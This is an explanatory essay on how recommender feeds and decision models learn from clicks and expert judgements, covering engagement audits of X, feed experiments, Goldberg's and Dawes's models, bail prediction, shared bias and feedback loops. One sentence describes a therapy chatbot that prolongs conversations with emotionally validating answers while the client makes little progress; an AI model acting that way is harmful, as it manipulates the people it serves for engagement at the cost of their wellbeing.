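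One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting and hard to turn off. The platform prefers to play the singer. Say a calm song is worth 10 to her and one of the singer's songs 8. Refusing the singer's song costs her 8 now, but it tells the algorithm what kind of listener she is, and she gets calm songs from then on. Let γ be the weight she gives to the next interaction relative to this one. Playing along is worth 8/(1 − γ) in total and refusing once is worth 10γ/(1 − γ), so refusing pays only if γ is above 0.8. In general, with $r_b$ for the worth of the rewarding item and $r_a$ for that of the tempting one, she has to look ahead further than

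$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

interactions, which is 5 in this case. Shirali calls this horizon the burden of alignment. A user who looks less far ahead accepts the tempting items and ends up serving the algorithm's objective. If the singer's songs were worth 9, the burden would be 10 interactions, so it is heaviest where the tempting item is nearly as good as the rewarding one and she loses least by giving in.

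The threshold applies when users like her are too few to change what the algorithm recommends by default. Fans who want to hear the singer all day make her task harder, because the algorithm initially treats her as one of them.

A button that lets the listener register disinterest with little effort, such as an extra click, reduces the burden. She can click and still play some of the tempting songs, whereas without the button she can signal only by giving up the song. If tempting songs keep her listening twice as long as calm ones, she can play up to about half of them without making it worthwhile for the system to recommend more. If the click lowers her payoff by 1, the round in which she signals brings her 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 instead of nothing, and the burden falls from 5 interactions to 3.5.

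These horizons are short because Shirali assumes that the algorithm already knows how each type of user behaves, so one refusal is enough to identify a user's type. A real recommender has to infer how users behave from noisy logs, and a real user probably has to give up more. The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Shirali describes a therapy chatbot that prolongs conversations with emotionally validating answers while the client makes little progress.

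### The audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured the gap between engagement and stated preference on Twitter, now X. In February 2023 they used a crowd-working site to recruit 806 American users who visited Twitter several times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, and covered the page so that they couldn't read ahead. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. This chronological timeline reflects users' own choices of whom to follow, so comparing the two sets shows what the algorithm adds.

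Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet: which emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said which way the tweet leaned, whether its author was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. Labels from GPT-4 were consistent with the participants' judgements.

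The table gives the effect of the algorithm relative to chronological order, in standard deviations of the chronological timeline.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets the algorithm selected were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. They left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (−0.17) and slightly better about their own side (+0.08). Sadness and anxiety also rose, though less than anger, and readers felt happier.

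The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to revealed preference. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Yet users preferred the political tweets they would have seen in date order to the ones the algorithm picked. They slightly preferred the algorithm's selection for tweets as a whole, so the audit shows a failure of engagement ranking on politics rather than a general one. Anger in political tweets gets a response from readers who would rather not have seen them.

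Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see others like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest, breaking ties at random. This selection was less angry, sad and anxious than Twitter's, and happier. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but nearly all of that reduction came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and the effect on how readers felt about the two sides did not differ significantly from that of Twitter's ranking. Giving people the tweets they say they want may therefore show them more views they already agree with. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility without adding tweets from the reader's own side.

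No participant used the third timeline as a feed, and it could draw on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. With a bigger pool, users might have found civil tweets from their opponents that they were glad to read. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users. The algorithm also affects the chronological baseline, because over the years its suggestions influence whom people follow.

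A later study reached a similar result with a different method and identified one of the signals as a likely cause. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American X users about their personal values, such as tradition, caring and independence, and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts the users followed matched their values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm amplified had a slight negative correlation with theirs (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

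Users' likes and reposts correlated with their stated values, at between 0.22 and 0.41, but their replies showed almost no correlation (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats). People often reply to argue. Replies made up under 7 percent of the recorded engagement, but the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which users argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more. They did not test this causally, and the data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. If they are right, part of the problem is how X weights different kinds of engagement, which it could change without asking users anything.

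### What happens to people who use different feeds

An audit shows a feed at one point in time. To learn how a feed affects people over weeks, researchers have to change what people see. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

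The algorithmic feed was more engaging than the chronological one. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on engagement than those who stayed. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching to the chronological feed was followed by a drop of 0.06, which is small enough to be chance. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch to chronological order and finds an average loss of 1.5 retweets per user, although engagement rose in about a third of the simulated runs. The remaining engagement was spread more evenly across the accounts people already followed.

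People who switched to the algorithm became somewhat more conservative in their policy priorities and their views on current events. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. The political attitudes of people who switched away from it did not change. Gauthier and colleagues trace this difference to the accounts that users follow. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. This may explain why a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, which academics ran with Meta, found no effect on attitudes when it replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. The algorithm could already have influenced whom users followed before the experiment began. Switching people to a chronological feed is therefore a poor way to test what would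 have happened if they had never used the algorithm.

Neither switch affected partisanship, life satisfaction or *affective polarization*, which is the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one. The result for affective polarization seems at odds with the audit, in which single tweets made readers think worse of their opponents. The reaction to a single tweet may fade, or chronological feeds may also contain enough hostility to hide the difference.

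Experiments that target the hostile posts do find an effect on polarization. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Participants who saw fewer posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes felt warmer toward the other party, by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale, while those who saw more felt colder. Rates of liking and reposting did not change significantly, so the experiment gave no sign that the platform needed these posts to keep people active.

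*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and longest of these tests. For six months, 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X with either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives. One alternative moved up posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and another added news from credible sources. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap in feelings between the parties by about 1.5 degrees. That is small, but the gap has grown by only about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly fewer good experiences on the platforms.

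That drop in good experiences is evidence against the assumption that users will prefer a feed with less conflict. A Bluesky experiment had a more encouraging result. William Brady and colleagues recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans for eight weeks around the 2024 election and built the feeds themselves, which Bluesky's open design allows. According to Northwestern University (2026), the engagement-based feed amplified toxic and moralised political posts. A more diverse feed and a chronological one showed people less of this without worsening their experience of the platform. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because they changed different things on different platforms, but they leave it unclear whether users generally enjoy a calmer feed.

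The evidence that engagement ranking promotes hostile posts is stronger than the evidence that it harms the people who read them. The measured changes in attitude are small, and neither X's own feeds nor the five alternatives had a detectable effect on well-being. However, these experiments changed only what some people saw, while everyone else kept posting for the old algorithm. If a platform changed its ranking for all users, writers would have different incentives, and the effects could be larger.

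### The case for engagement

For a lot of content, engagement tracks value reasonably well. In Kleinberg and colleagues' example, the calculus tutorial with the most views might be the best one. The audit supports this outside politics, since users slightly preferred Twitter's selection overall. The finding that likes and reposts match people's stated values supports it too. Engagement also reflects what people do when they have something at stake, even if it is only their time. People give up almost nothing by answering a survey, and they may say what they think they ought to want.

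Defenders can add that users are free to leave. A platform that wastes people's time will lose them, and companies know this, so they test new rankings for *retention* (the share of users who keep coming back) as well as for minutes and clicks. In the two-selves model, retention is a better signal of quality than session length because the deliberating self decides whether to open the app. A user who returns has in effect judged that her visits are worth more than the alternative.

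But that judgement only rules out feeds that are worse for the user than leaving. On feed B she gets a utility of 1, which is above zero, so she keeps coming back, although feed A would have given her 20. High retention can therefore hide the fact that a feed wastes most of her time. Competition would help, since a better rival makes leaving more attractive, but a user whose friends are all on one platform can't easily take them along.

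If people open an app out of habit, that decision is impulsive too, and the visit may not be worth more to them than the alternative. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments that induced people to give up social media. On average they were no less happy without it, and some were happier. If every visit had been worth more than the alternative, they should have been worse off.

There is little direct evidence on retention, and it is mixed. In the X experiment, 82 percent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed said they were using X at least as much as before, compared with 77 percent of those who stayed on the chronological one, so the algorithm did help to keep people. Taking it away had little effect. Of those who lost it, 79 percent said the same, compared with 80.5 percent of those who kept it, a difference that could be chance. With Stray and colleagues' alternative rankings,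 daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit and rose by 19 on X. These figures cover only desktop browsing by people who kept the extension installed, but changes of that size would hardly threaten a platform's business.

Milli and colleagues report on a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that ranking partly by users' survey answers can improve retention. The companies haven't published the underlying experiments, so outsiders can't check this. If it is correct, ranking by engagement alone doesn't even maximise the number of people who come back. Platforms still use survey answers sparingly, because they are rarer than clicks and harder to predict.

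## How bias in human decisions is learned and kept

Developers can train a model on hospitals', courts' and employers' records of their staff's decisions, much as they train a feed on clicks. Psychologists showed more than fifty years ago that such a model is often more accurate than the staff. Their explanation also predicts which of the staff's mistakes the model will repeat.

### Models that outperform the experts they copy

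In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. Each psychologist had rated 861 patients using 11 scores from a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced the ratings. He used the patients' actual diagnoses only afterward, to check the accuracy of the psychologists and the weighted sums.

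| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Simple formula fitted to the diagnoses | 0.44 |

Goldberg found that 86 percent of the models were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. When he built each model using about 86 patients and tested it on the rest, 72 percent were still more accurate.

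His explanation is that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired or bored may rate the same test results differently from one day to the next, while a formula always gives the same answer. The formula also loses something, because a psychologist may notice a telling combination of scores that no weighted sum can express. Goldberg used an existing equation to compare the two effects:

$$r_{\text{psychologist}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{model}} = G R_e$$

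- $R_e$ is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses (0.46).
- $R_s$ is how well a psychologist's model predicts that psychologist's own ratings (0.77 on average).
- G is the correlation between the psychologist's weighted sum and the best one (0.68).
- C reflects what the psychologist gets right beyond any weighted sum (0.08).

The model's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Inconsistency lowers the psychologist's accuracy by 0.07 from that figure, and insights missing from the model raise it by about 0.05, so the model is slightly more accurate.

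When Dawes tested models built from experts' judgements, the experts' useful contribution was to know which facts mattered and in which direction, while how they weighed those facts against each other added little. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, he gave the facts random weights and kept only their direction, so that a higher test score still counted in an applicant's favour. In five sets of data, the random weights did about as well on average as the weights taken from experts, and equal weights did better than both. For example, when people predicted the first-year grades of graduate students at Illinois, the correlation between predicted and actual grades was 0.33. It was 0.50 for models of those people, 0.51 for random weights and 0.60 for equal weights.

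Dawes knew of one published study in which people predicted better than models of their own judgments. In it, 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74 percent of the time and the models 72 percent. When Goldberg later rescaled the financial data, the models did better than the officers. Predictions based only on the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities were right 80 percent of the time.

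Economists have since found the same pattern among judges in New York City, who decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. They trained a model, the "predicted judge," to predict the judges' decisions from the case files, without any data on which defendants later failed to appear in court. They then took the defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released and worked out what would happen if the city jailed some of them. The next most lenient fifth of judges jailed a further 6.6 percent of defendants, and missed court appearances were 9.9 percent lower. Using the predicted judge to choose the same number of people to jail would have lowered missed appearances by 13.4 percent. Choosing them with a model trained on missed appearances would have lowered missed appearances by 20.1 percent.

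Part of this advantage could have come from pooling many judges' opinions. But models trained on individual judges also did better than the judges, so consistency must account for some of it. The economists concluded that judges give too much weight to things missing from the file, which might include a defendant's demeanour in court. All these figures were calculated from past cases, and no court used the predicted judge.

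### Why averaging keeps shared errors

Suppose an expert decides a case with features x, such as the scores on a test or the contents of a file. The decision can be written as

$$d = f(x) + b(x) + \varepsilon$$

where f(x) is the right answer, b(x) is an error that experts tend to share about cases of this kind, and ε is an error that varies between experts and from day to day and averages out to zero. A model trained on many decisions estimates the average decision for each kind of case, which is f(x) + b(x). More data reduces the influence of ε but does nothing about b(x).

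Removing random error from people's judgments can make the error they share more harmful. In a hypothetical company, 100 managers score job applicants. Each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, and every manager takes 3 points off graduates of a certain college. Two equally good applicants apply, one of them from that college. A single manager prefers the other applicant only 58 percent of the time, because the random error often outweighs the penalty. If the company averages all 100 scores, the random error shrinks to 1 point and the other applicant wins 98 percent of the time. A model that learned the managers' average perfectly would prefer the other applicant every time, even though the penalty is still 3 points.

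Averaging all 29 of Goldberg's psychologists raised G only from 0.68 to 0.72. If each had weighted the scores wrongly in a different way, averaging would have cancelled most of the mistakes and brought G close to 1, so the psychologists must have shared many of their mistakes. Goldberg quotes a warning from 1965 that a model built this way will reproduce any misconceptions the judges share.

### The inversion problem

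The goal in these cases is to learn what an expert would conclude on reflection, but the data records what the expert did at the time. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that this difficulty arises almost everywhere that models learn from people. They call it an inversion problem because the developer has to work backward from behaviour to the mental state behind it. A submarine crew similarly uses the physics of sound to work out a distance from the delay of an echo. Without a comparable account of how preferences or expertise lead to behaviour, a developer can only predict the behaviour, and more data improves that prediction without bringing it any closer to what the developer wanted.

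A feed learns from users' clicks, although the goal is to find what they would want on reflection. An AI system for radiology learns from what radiologists wrote about x-rays, which may contain errors. These may be as much as 25 percent more common near the end of a long shift. Radiologists may also expect that an abnormal x-ray is due after several normal ones. In one experiment, many radiologists failed to notice a picture of a gorilla that researchers had superimposed on an x-ray.

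A model learns these errors if they correlate with something visible in the image. If tired radiologists overlook findings at random, the errors mostly average out, although the model may learn to report too few problems overall. If they overlook faint shadows in particular, too many faint shadows in the training data will be labelled "normal", and the model will learn to ignore them. Developers usually test such a model by checking how often it agrees with radiologists on new x-rays, which can't reveal the error because those radiologists make it too.

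A shared error is easier to see in baseball, because the rules define the right answer. A pitch is a strike if it passes through a rectangular zone, but the zone that umpires call is a shorter and wider oval. A model trained on umpires' calls would learn the oval. Medicine rarely has such a clear definition of the right answer, and even a biopsy result is usually a pathologist's opinion.

Shared errors can also affect some groups more than others. Kleinberg and colleagues cite 2021 research by Pierson and others, which found that clinicians are more likely to miss physical problems in the knees of Black and low-income patients. Developers usually train tools for detecting knee pain on clinicians' assessments, not on the pain itself. Such a tool would learn to rate these patients' knees as healthier than they are, and doctors might mistake its rating for independent confirmation of their own.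 Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they have less direct evidence of harm from professional tools than from social media, where researchers have compared what people want with what an algorithm shows them.

### Rushed choices in the laboratory

Much of that evidence comes from *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023). The two-selves model explains overuse by distinguishing impulsive from deliberate choices, and Agan and colleagues apply a similar distinction to prejudice. Psychologists have found that people favour their own group more when they decide quickly. If they are right, a model trained on quick decisions should be more biased than one trained on slow decisions by the same kind of people.

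In their formal version, a post is worth u to a user, and g is 1 if the post comes from another group and 0 if it comes from the user's own. The log-odds that the user engages with the post are

$$u\,(1 - b\,g)$$

where b is the strength of the bias, which is larger when the user acts fast. Take a post with u = 1. The user engages with it 73 percent of the time if it comes from her own group. If it comes from another group, the figure is 71 percent when b is 0.1 and 67 percent when b is 0.3. A ranking based on engagement would put the other group's post lower in both cases, even though she values the two posts equally.

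To test the prediction, Agan and colleagues asked volunteers to choose four films to watch from a list of 42. Each film came with a real review and an invented recommender whose name suggested a race and a gender. The researchers assigned the names to films at random, so differences between the films could not explain a preference for certain names. They counted a recommender as own-group if the name matched the volunteer's race or gender. They gave half the volunteers 15 minutes and told them this was plenty of time. They gave the others five minutes, warned them that this was not much, and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds.

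The researchers then trained one model on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. Both models ranked the films for the same participants, whose choices were not in the training data. The first experiment had 981 participants, recruited to reflect the racial make-up of the United States. The second had 753, all of them white men.

| | Choices: own-group advantage (percentage points) | Model's ranking: own-group advantage (places) |
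|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, unhurried | 0.9 to 1.4, depending on the calculation | 1.0 |
| Experiment 1, rushed | about 3 | 2.7 |
| Experiment 2, unhurried | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Experiment 2, rushed | 0.5 | 3.3 |

The first experiment supports the theory. Participants chose about 18 percent of the films that other groups recommended, so a three-point advantage is substantial. The model trained on rushed choices was more than twice as biased as the other model.

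The second experiment is harder to interpret because neither group of participants showed a preference that the researchers could distinguish from zero, yet both models ranked own-group films clearly higher. Agan and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which works as it did for the 100 managers. In a simulation, they gave own-group posts a click rate one percentage point higher and added larger differences between posts, most of which came from features the model didn't have. With their settings, a randomly chosen own-group post has a higher click rate than one from another group about 56 percent of the time. Because the model lacks those features, it predicts a higher rate for the own-group post about 76 percent of the time.

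The models in the second experiment may also have learned a pattern that arose by chance. The rushed participants favoured their own group slightly less than the unhurried ones did, but the model trained on their choices favoured it more, which the theory doesn't explain. So only the first experiment provides evidence that haste makes people's choices more biased. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025), a trial registration, describes a plan to repeat the test with 1,600 white men, enough to detect an extra bias of 2.1 percentage points under time pressure, about the size of the effect in the first experiment.

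### News Feed and friend suggestions

Agan and colleagues also compared Facebook's News Feed algorithm, which ranks posts, with its People You May Know algorithm, which ranks possible new friends. People scroll past posts quickly but give more thought to choosing friends. In a survey of 300 Americans, respondents reported deliberating more about friend suggestions on every measure, by 0.22 standard deviations on a combined index.

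For the main audit, 662 American Facebook users shared their screens in a video call. Research assistants recorded the first 60 posts in each user's feed and the apparent race of anyone who had posted. The users rated how much they wanted to see each person's post, from 1 to 7. They didn't know that the study was about race, and none of the 50 the researchers asked guessed it. For 436 of the users, the assistants also recorded the first 60 friend suggestions, and the users rated how familiar each suggested person was.

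When users wanted to see two posts equally, News Feed placed the one from their own racial group 1.19 places higher on average (standard error 0.21). A post that a user rated one standard deviation higher appeared 1.7 places higher, so being from the user's own racial group moved a post up about as much as a rating 0.7 standard deviations higher. The users' own ratings hardly differed between the groups.

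For friend suggestions, people from the user's own group appeared 0.24 places lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data rule out an own-group advantage of more than about 0.19 places.

The researchers repeated the audit with 200 users in India and compared Hindus with Muslims. News Feed placed posts by friends of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher, with a standard error of 0.40. The difference for friend suggestions was about a fifth of a place, but because the sample was smaller, an advantage of up to 0.84 places remains possible.

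The same contrast appeared in two countries, along different social divisions, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence. This does not show that haste is the cause, because the two algorithms differ in other ways. The News Feed comparison controls for how much users wanted to see a post, but the other controls only for familiarity, and people don't want to befriend everyone they recognise. News Feed ranks posts by existing friends, and users may be closer to friends from their own group. The bias persisted among posts by non-relatives, though other kinds of closeness could still contribute to it. The audit covered only the first 60 items in each list, so it would have missed any bias in what Facebook left out altogether.

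Kleinberg and colleagues treat the audit as a case of the inversion problem with real consequences, because a user who has made the effort to befriend someone from another group then sees less of that person. An average shift of one place is small for any single post but could weaken many friendships across billions of users, though the audit did not measure this.

### How a model's output returns as data

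A biased model can influence the choices that train its successor. Agan and colleagues reproduced one step of this process in a third film experiment, with 757 white men, all under time pressure. Half saw the films in random order, and the rest saw them ranked by a model trained on the rushed choices from the second experiment. On average, the model placed own-group films 8.3 places higher.

Participants favoured own-group recommendations by 0.8 percentage points with the random order, which was not distinguishable from zero, and by 4.3 points with the model's order. The model had been trained on choices with no detectable bias, but it led new participants to make clearly biased ones, mainly because people choose from the top of a list. A developer who retrained on the new choices would have good statistical evidence of a preference that the first model had largely created.

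Agan and colleagues looked for the same effect on Facebook. Own-group posts made up 45 percent of the posts users most wanted to see and 50.5 percent of the first ten that News Feed showed. Among about a hundred of the users, own-group posts made up 60 percent of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. The researchers suggest that the ranking and the users' own habits each add to the bias. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because own-group posts also made up about 60 percent of all the posts the audit recorded, so the users' reactions may only have reflected who posted.

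In professional work, the strength of the loop depends on how far people defer to the tool. An experiment in Philadelphia in 1981 randomly gave 8 of 16 judges bail guidelines based on statistical predictions. Across 1,920 cases, those judges' decisions matched the guidelines much more often than the other judges' decisions did. In New York, judges gave only modest weight to an older risk score based on six questions, perhaps because it did not predict very well. Neither comparison included retraining a model on the affected decisions, so they measure deference rather than a complete loop.

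A simple calculation shows what deference could do over several rounds. Let h be the bias in the professionals' own views and $m_t$ the bias of the current model. If they give the model's recommendation a weight of w and their own view a weight of 1 − w, their decisions have a bias of

$$m_{t+1} = w\,m_t + (1-w)\,h$$

which is also the bias of the next model if the developer trains it on those decisions. As long as h stays the same, the model's bias settles at h, so this kind of deference preserves the bias without increasing it.

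The harm appears when the professionals become less biased. Suppose the managers in the earlier example realise that their 3-point penalty is unfair and drop it, so that h is 0. Without a model, the penalty disappears at once. If they give a weight of 0.8 to a model trained on their old decisions, the penalty in their decisions is 2.4 points in the first round, 1.9 in the second and still about 1 point in the fifth. Training on a mixture of new and old records would make it last longer.

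The calculation assumes that the managers' own views are independent of the model. The bias could grow if working with the model changed those views, or if managers saw only the applicants at the top of its ranking. It would disappear much faster if managers decided some applications without seeing the recommendation and the developer trained the model only on those decisions.

### Better decisions to learn from

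Developers can get better training data by asking several experts to judge each case. The average judgment of Goldberg's 29 psychologists predicted the diagnosis better than a typical psychologist or a typical model did. Panels are expensive because every member has to judge every case, but a developer can have one label a limited number of cases and then train a model on those labels. In Goldberg's data, a model of the panel was nearly as accurate as the panel itself (0.33 against 0.35).

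However, a panel mostly removes random error, not bias that its members share, so they need to have different blind spots. A panel of umpires, for example, would presumably still call an oval strike zone instead of the rectangular one in the rules.

Developers can also try to learn from more careful decisions. A hospital could record how long each radiologist had been working before reading an x-ray. With this data, a model could estimate how fatigue affects diagnoses and predict what a rested radiologist would say. As of 2023, Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no medical tool that accounted for fatigue, and developers typically didn't collect data on working hours.

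Agan and colleagues propose using a small survey to correct bias in feeds. A platform would ask some users how much they want to see certain posts and compare their answers with what they engage with. It would then train a model to predict the gap from the features of a post, and use the predictions to adjust the ranking for everybody. The platform wouldn't have to decide in advance which groups might suffer from bias, because the model would learn which features are associated with the gap. Withholding race from the algorithm would probably not work, since education, location and language can reveal much of the same information.

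A platform with too few survey answers could compare quick behaviour, such as pausing over a post, with slower behaviour, such as writing a comment. Impulsive bias is most likely for posts where the two suggest different preferences. But slow behaviour can also be biased, as it was among the unhurried participants in the first film experiment. It can also be a worse guide than quick behaviour, as with the replies on X that Epstein and colleagues studied. To estimate what people would choose without impulsive bias, the platform has to assume how quickly the bias declines as people think longer. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that psychology usually predicts the direction of such effects but not their size.

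*Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an algorithm as a "thought partner" that helps a person work out what they would choose after weighing all the available information. Decisions made this way could be better training data, but the model would have helped to shape them, so a developer could no longer treat them as an independent check on the model.

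### Learning from outcomes

A model trained on what happened to people doesn't have to reproduce experts' opinions of them. In Goldberg's study, a formula fitted to patients' actual diagnoses was considerably more accurate than models fitted to the psychologists' judgments. In New York, a model trained on missed court appearances did better than one trained to predict judges' decisions.

Dawes describes doctors who examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features of each biopsy and rated the overall severity of the disease. The ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did. The doctors knew which features to look for but not how to combine them, so only their observations were worth learning from.

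Outcomes are often known only for the people who were selected. Dawes studied graduate admissions at the University of Oregon, where the admissions committee's ratings correlated only 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the students. A formula fitted to the faculty's ratings reached 0.38 on students who were not used to fit it. Only 23 of the 111 students had usable committee ratings, so the comparison is rough. More importantly, all 111 had been admitted, so nobody knew how the rejected applicants would have done.

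Selection can also make poor judgement look good. An admissions officer who sees a student succeed may feel vindicated, although the programme contributed to that success. Dawes compares this to a waiter who expects a poor tip from certain customers, gives them less attention and receives a poor tip.

Bail decisions have the same problem, because no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court if released. A developer who assumes that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar files may be wrong, because judges may have seen something that the files leave out. Suppose judges never release young defendants with gang tattoos, and the files don't mention tattoos. If those defendants are riskier, a model that learned only from the released young defendants would underestimate the risk of releasing the jailed ones.

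The economists who studied New York's judges dealt with this partly by using differences between the judges. Judges in the same courthouse at the same time of year had similar cases, but some released far more people than others. The most lenient judges' records therefore show the behavior of some defendants whom a stricter judge would have jailed. The economists asked only which of these released defendants to jail, so they could rely entirely on observed outcomes.

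The economists also estimated that missed appearances would fall by 24.7 percent if the model made every decision and released as many people as the judges did. This figure depends on guesses about whether people who were jailed would have appeared in court if released. In the worst case, where everyone whom the most lenient judges would have jailed misses a court date, more than half of the improvement remains.

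Training on outcomes did not by itself reduce racial disparities. The model had no information on race, but members of racial and ethnic minorities would have made up 90.1 percent of the people jailed under it, compared with 88.9 percent under the judges. The economists calculated that the city could hold the racial make-up of the jail population at the judges' level and still get almost all of the reduction in missed appearances. An outcome also measures only part of what a decision is meant to achieve. A judge may care about a defendant's job or family, but a model trained to prevent missed appearances would use that information only if it helped predict them.

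Courts can learn from their lenient judges because judges who see similar cases reach different decisions. An employer that screens every application with the same model has no such variation, so it would have to hire some of the applicants the model rejects to find out how they perform.

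## Why systems learn only from what they have shown

A recommendation feed is in the same position as that employer. A video that the system never shows gets no clicks, so the system has no evidence that anyone would have liked it and continues not to show it. This distortion is called *exposure bias*, and it arises because people can choose only among the items they are shown. It would remain even if every click were a considered judgement, because the system would still have no clicks on the items it never showed.

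### How a small lead grows

Suppose a site ranks articles by past clicks, and two equally good articles have 6 and 5. The one with 6 goes on top. If 10 percent of visitors click the top article and 4 percent click the second, the next 1,000 visits bring 100 clicks to one and 40 to the other, for totals of 106 and 45. An analyst who assumed that position made no difference would find a gap of about five standard errors and conclude that visitors clearly preferred the first article. If the articles had started with 5 and 6 clicks instead, the analyst would have been just as sure of the opposite. More traffic widens the gap, and after 10,000 visits the totals are 1,006 and 405. A third article of the same quality that started with 4 clicks would stay at 4 if the page had room for only two articles.

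Engineers call the advantage an item gets from being listed first *position bias*. They call a system's tendency to over-recommend items that are already popular *popularity bias*. Good items also become popular, so a system can't ignore popularity. Stoecker and colleagues note that the hard part is telling whether an item is popular because it is good or because the system promoted it.

The 10 and 4 percent are invented, but position does affect what people pick. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's feed of popular posts, ten posts at a time. They rotated the order so that different people saw the same post in different places. Participants had two minutes to pick one to three posts they wanted to read more about. Moving a post from the top to places 6 to 10 cut the odds that someone picked it by about 40 percent.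 Participants also rated posts for relevance, trustworthiness and quality, and position had no detectable effect on these ratings. Only 4.6 percent of participants named position as a reason for their choices.

So a lower position can lose a post a good share of its clicks, even if people like it just as much. The top post got 13 percent of all picks and the tenth got 9 percent, a smaller gap than in the example. But these participants were given ten posts on a static page and told to choose. Position probably matters more on a real feed, where someone who stops scrolling after three posts never sees the tenth.

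### Simulated users who grow alike

Outsiders can rarely watch a platform's recommender retrain for months, so much of the early work on the loop's effects used simulations. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates 100 users whose tastes never change. Ten new items arrive at each step, and each user picks one item she hasn't had before. Her choice depends on how much she expects to enjoy an item and on its place in her list, with a weight of 1 for the top place, 0.57 for the second and 0.16 for the tenth. The simulation assigns every item a true value for every user, so the researchers could compare ordinary recommenders with an ideal one that ranks by true value.

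The researchers measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one of them had consumed. Two users with ten items each and five in common score 5/15, or one third. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the researchers looked for overlap beyond what the ideal recommender produced.

When a recommender trained only once, the choices of similar users overlapped slightly too much at first, and then the excess shrank. When it retrained at every step on choices it had influenced, the excess overlap kept growing, but users' enjoyment of what they picked did not rise to match. This happened with all four realistic recommenders, which ranked items by overall popularity, item attributes, the choices of a user's friends or patterns in everyone's past choices. Users who got less value from their choices generally had more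 excess overlap with the user most similar to them.

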